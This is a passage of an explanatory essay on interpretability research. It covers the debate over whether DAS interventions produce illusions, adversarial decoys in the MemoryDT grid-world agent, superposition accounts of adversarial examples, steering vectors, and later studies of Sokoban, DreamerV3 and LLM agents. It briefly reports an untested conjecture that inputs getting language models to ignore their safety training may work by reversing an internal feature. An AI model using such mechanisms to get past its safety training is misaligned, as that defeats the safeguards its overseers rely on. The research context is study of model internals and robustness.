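*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes part of this dispute measurable. It compares the effect of copying one direction with the effect of copying the entire internal state at the same place. Copying the entire state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself produces there. To a first approximation, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the entire state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the entire state only if the others combined have an opposing effect.

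For example, suppose an input changes a state by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the state's two values. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because the part left out would have lowered it by 0.207. Training for larger effects will favour such directions. In six small language models, DAS with its usual objective had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They leave open whether the excess is an illusion or a sign of hidden structure.

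The objection is much weaker against MemoryDT. It applies only to the direct intervention, because the decoys are changes to the input. The instruction direction used in that intervention came from PCA on stored vectors, which does not select directions for their effect on the output. PCA finds directions of high variation, so it is unlikely to pick out a dormant direction, along which ordinary inputs hardly vary.

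The location of the intervention also makes an illusion less likely. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening at bottlenecks, where all the relevant information must pass through the edited activations. The observation embedding is a bottleneck because the rest of the network receives information about the view only through it. Copying the whole embedding from a swapped view would therefore reproduce the real swap exactly, with a restored logit difference of 1. MemoryDT's decoys stayed below 1. The scores above 1 in the second model need not indicate an illusion either, since two decoys can move the projection further than a swap does.

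PCA used vectors from four squares, but in an ordinary opening view the instruction appears on only one of them. Part of the direction could therefore come from the vectors for looking back or turning early, and that part might be dormant in the opening view. The model would still have learned that part for this task, unlike the accidental direction in the toy network, but the direct intervention would reproduce a real swap less faithfully. One could check this by splitting the change made by a real swap into its component along *v* and the remainder, and applying each separately. If the component along *v* had nearly the full effect and the remainder almost none, the model would be using this direction to detect the instruction in ordinary episodes as well as in altered ones.

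## What the result adds to work on adversarial examples and on agents

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist and why an input made to fool one network often fools another. Two of the proposed explanations are relevant to MemoryDT: the patterns that networks learn from their data, and the way networks fit many features into a limited space.

### Features, bugs and interference

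In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise from useful features of the training data. These features are patterns that predict the correct label but that a small change to the input can reverse, and networks learn them because they help with classification. Suppose someone alters a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, then labels it "cat". A new network trained on such pictures classifies unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must contain real information about cats.

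Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list this result among six facts about adversarial examples, and they argue that superposition could account for all six. The reading along a feature's direction is the feature's own strength plus the interference from the others:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Here *h* is the network's internal vector, *a* is the strength of each feature and *v* is its direction, scaled to length 1. If 100 other features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for feature *j* by 1 without changing its actual strength. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their contributions rarely add up like this.

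To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Training on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition. They also studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is weaker, because the measure is indirect and they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on robustness.

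Stevinson and colleagues made a more exact prediction. Their network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the largest total, but the evidence passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Since the right answer is a matter of addition, they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the true class. Let input *i* add the vector *v* to the narrow layer, and let *w* be the direction along which the network reads a class. To turn class *s* into class *t*, the most effective small attack changes each input in proportion to

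$$v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

The attacks that a standard search found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

The same geometry explained how often attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were statistically independent, networks from different training runs arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% did. A third data set linked all the classes in one cyclic pattern, which led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, though other causes exist.

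### What the decoys exploit

Bloom and Bailey chose their decoys with almost the same arithmetic, but the vectors overlap for a different reason. A good decoy is an object with a large score of the opposite sign in their feature map.

In one of the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues attacked, a change that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", though neither class is relevant to the choice between a truck and a car. In MemoryDT, a ball at (4,2) is closely related to the instruction, because an agent looking back from the corridor sees the instruction there. The decoys carry the feature that the later layers read, on squares where an opening view would not normally contain it.

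The two accounts therefore imply different results for a larger network. Interference between unrelated features should fade as a network gets more dimensions. But the decoys should probably still work on a 2,000-dimension version of MemoryDT, which nobody seems to have trained, because training would still favour a common direction for objects that mean the same thing.

Both the "features" view and the superposition account predict that decoys will transfer to a second model, so the transfer that Bloom and Bailey count in favour of the "features" view doesn't distinguish between them. The 98% transfer rate came from superposition in networks trained on similar data, and the two MemoryDT models learned from the same recordings. Better evidence for the "features" view is that the agent can really see the instruction in the squares where the decoys were placed. The feature is still unusual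 for this debate, which mostly concerns patterns that people don't notice, because whether the instruction is a key is the first thing a person would look for.

Antipodal pairs also have a different effect in MemoryDT than in the toy networks. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dipped when features formed such pairs, but they don't settle why. The reason may be that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small contributions. In MemoryDT, many pairs lie along roughly the same line, so the contributions do add up. Bloom and Bailey wonder whether twenty weak decoys could have the same effect as two strong ones.

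They also conjecture that some inputs that get language models to ignore their safety training work by reversing an internal feature in a similar way, but they did not test this.

### Interpretability and robustness

Some researchers hold that interpretable networks are more robust, and vice versa. Vision models trained on adversarial examples do tend to have parts that people can recognise. Gorton and Lewis expect the goals of interpretability and robustness to coincide if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability.

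MemoryDT is a counterexample to the simple version of this claim. It detects the instruction by adding up the evidence from every square, a method that is easy to understand but also makes the model easy to fool. Bloom and Bailey argue that a model that resisted the decoys and still did well on ordinary episodes would need more complicated circuits, and so would be harder to interpret.

The first half of that argument is convincing. The model could ignore a ball at (4,2) in the opening view and still recognise it when looking back only if the ball's effect depended on the agent's position. A plain sum cannot do this, because each object contributes the same amount whatever else is in view. The second half is less certain, since a rule with one extra condition may still be easy to understand. Training MemoryDT on views with decoys and then examining it would help to settle this. Bloom and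 Bailey didn't do so, and they call their result only weak support for the idea that interpretability and robustness don't always go together.

### The comparison with steering vectors

Researchers can change what a language model writes by adding a steering vector to its internal state. One way to make this vector is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, take the difference between the resulting states, and multiply it by a chosen factor. Adding the difference works better than adding the state from one prompt alone, and how well it works depends on the factor. Bloom and Bailey suggest that MemoryDT may help explain both facts.

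If the vector for a key at (2,6) is again *m* + *d* and the ball's is *m* − *d*, replacing the key with the ball adds −2*d*. Adding a ball without removing the key adds *m* − *d*, which is half the change in the relevant direction plus a component unrelated to the instruction. So one decoy leaves the original feature partly in place, and Bloom and Bailey think a steering vector made from a single prompt may fail for the same reason. The instruction feature is also strong in some objects' vectors and weak in others. If features in language models vary in strength like this, the factor needed to overcome them will vary too.

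Bloom and Bailey do not present these ideas as new, and they ran no steering experiment on a language model. The analogy also simplifies the real case. In MemoryDT, adding an object adds exactly its vector, but deeper in a language model, each internal state already mixes information from many words, and the parts need not combine by simple addition.

### Why study a small decision transformer?

Bloom and Bailey studied this grid-world player to learn about agents more generally. A decision transformer is built and trained much like a language model, and the reward-to-go steers it somewhat as an instruction steers a chatbot. But it is far smaller, and an experimenter can state the goals of its tasks exactly. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom pointed out that an agent can complete such a task only if many separate predictions lead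 to consistent choices. That consistency seemed much easier to study in a model that fetches a key to open a door than in a chatbot trying to start a business.

Jay Bailey recalls in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that the project set out to look for something like "goals" inside the model, on the theory that they were more likely to appear there than in GPT-2. (He credits the analysis almost entirely to Bloom and says that he mainly did engineering work and figures.)

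The instruction feature is only part of a goal in this sense. It records which object the agent saw, but the model also needs the reward-to-go to determine which object to approach. Bloom and Bailey did not establish how the model combines the two.

In the comments on their post, Charlie Steiner called the project cool but doubted it mattered for alignment, "since it's such a toy model". Bloom replied that the answer depends on whether small models follow the same principles as large ones, whether studying small models reveals those principles, and whether knowing them is useful. He thought MemoryDT had a better chance than most toy models because of its size and its similarity to language models.

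Bloom expected the general recipe to work in larger models, even with more features, more complicated circuits and less knowledge of the training data. Steiner suggested that at least direct intervention on a feature might work the same way. Bloom was less sure, because features in a larger model may overlap or occupy more than one dimension. Neither could settle the question from MemoryDT, whose results are harder to generalise because its grid encoding provided part of the linear structure before training.

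### What became of the project

A few months later, in an update to funders on Manifund, a platform for research grants, Bloom wrote that he and Bailey had got several negative results before finding the instruction feature. They had been trying to trace MemoryDT's circuits, the specific heads and neurons that carry out each step. He said they got these results because the model's computation was spread over many components and because some of his intuitions about superposition had been wrong.

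Bloom's earlier model had been much easier. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, disabling one of its two attention heads was enough to make it walk into obstacles. But that model had a single layer, and he had removed some of the nonlinear steps to simplify the analysis. MemoryDT has 24 heads in three layers.

After the MemoryDT post, Bloom worked with Matthew Watkins on how GPT-J, an openly available language model, represents spelling. Language models receive words or pieces of words as single tokens rather than as sequences of letters. Bloom and Watkins found linear representations of letters in the token embeddings and could edit them. But when they deleted a letter from a token's representation, the model predicted a later letter of the same word. Bloom took this as a sign that predicting the effect of changing a concept in a model may be a separate challenge from identifying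 it. In MemoryDT, changing the feature had mostly had the predicted effect, perhaps because the task gives the model few other uses for it.

Neither post was especially popular on LessWrong, the forum where they appeared. Bloom wrote that he could not claim to have "moved the needle on alignment or mechanistic interpretability much", partly because the project was a bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. He moved to sparse autoencoders, which he compared to DNA sequencing in cell biology, and wrote a software library for training them. Bailey left interpretability for a job with the British government's AI task force.

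That may be why none of the follow-up work Bloom and Bailey promised appears to have been published. They had said they would show how MemoryDT's circuits use the instruction feature, explain why the turn sometimes fails to reverse, and study the reward-to-go and the course of training. The original result also appears not to have been independently replicated. The closest later work, *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025), studied other decision transformers. It measured the lengths, spread and angles of embeddings in models trained on simulated walking and running, and correlated these measures with performance. It did not look for a direction with a particular meaning or change one to see what the model would do.

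### Later studies of agents

Researchers have since gone further with other agents, though not all tested their explanations by intervening. The most thorough example uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network's internal state consists of channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. They found that many channels hold the plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means the network will push a box on that square to the right.

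To test this, they erased what the 59 plan channels carried over from earlier steps, which cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from 37 plan channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%, while erasing it from the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. These results show that the network needs the plan channels. They also edited the movement channels to make the network take a different action of their choosing, which worked 88.1% of the time. This shows that changing the channels is enough to change the network's behaviour, and Bloom and Bailey have only this second kind of evidence.

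Taufeeque and colleagues also explained much of how the plan arises. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other training runs. No one has done a similar circuit analysis of MemoryDT.

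The closest comparison on memory is Sobotka's *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025), which studies an agent that has a recurrent memory and learns a predictive model of its environment. Sobotka searched for small subnetworks that could do the task alone, and found some that kept full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is strong evidence that a small part of the network is sufficient for the task. It is weaker evidence that the full agent works the same way, because applying the subnetworks to undertrained agents improved their performance, so selecting which parameters to keep can evidently add some skill.

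Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a six-layer transformer with 256 dimensions, which is closer to MemoryDT. It sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and has to infer the rule by seeing which moves the game accepts. The agent typically tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move. Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's internal states and looked for features that were active mainly when the agent chose a certain shape or bucket. Features that were right at least 80% of the time covered 78.5% of the shape choices and all of the bucket choices.

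The perfect score for buckets is less impressive than it sounds because the bucket is part of the agent's action, and Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's action scores. They also matched features to labels only afterward and report no experiment in which they changed a feature. An obvious test would be to suppress the features for one bucket and see whether the agent chose another. Without that test, we can't rule out that the features reflect a choice the agent makes by other means.

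Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, show that this worry is realistic. They studied three language models acting as agents in a simulated web shop and in a 5 by 5 grid where the agent sees only adjacent squares. A linear readout of the models' internal states could identify the best available action. In the grid, the readout was right while the model chose a worse action in 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

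The best direction for reading a fact from a model's internal state need not be the one that changes its decision. Pushing the state along the readout's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues got better results with a direction learned from how the state changes naturally, for example when they marked a square as blocked instead of free. Steering the weakest model along this direction raised its success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%.

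MemoryDT passed the corresponding test in most layouts, though Bloom and Bailey leave open how their directions compare with the best causal ones.
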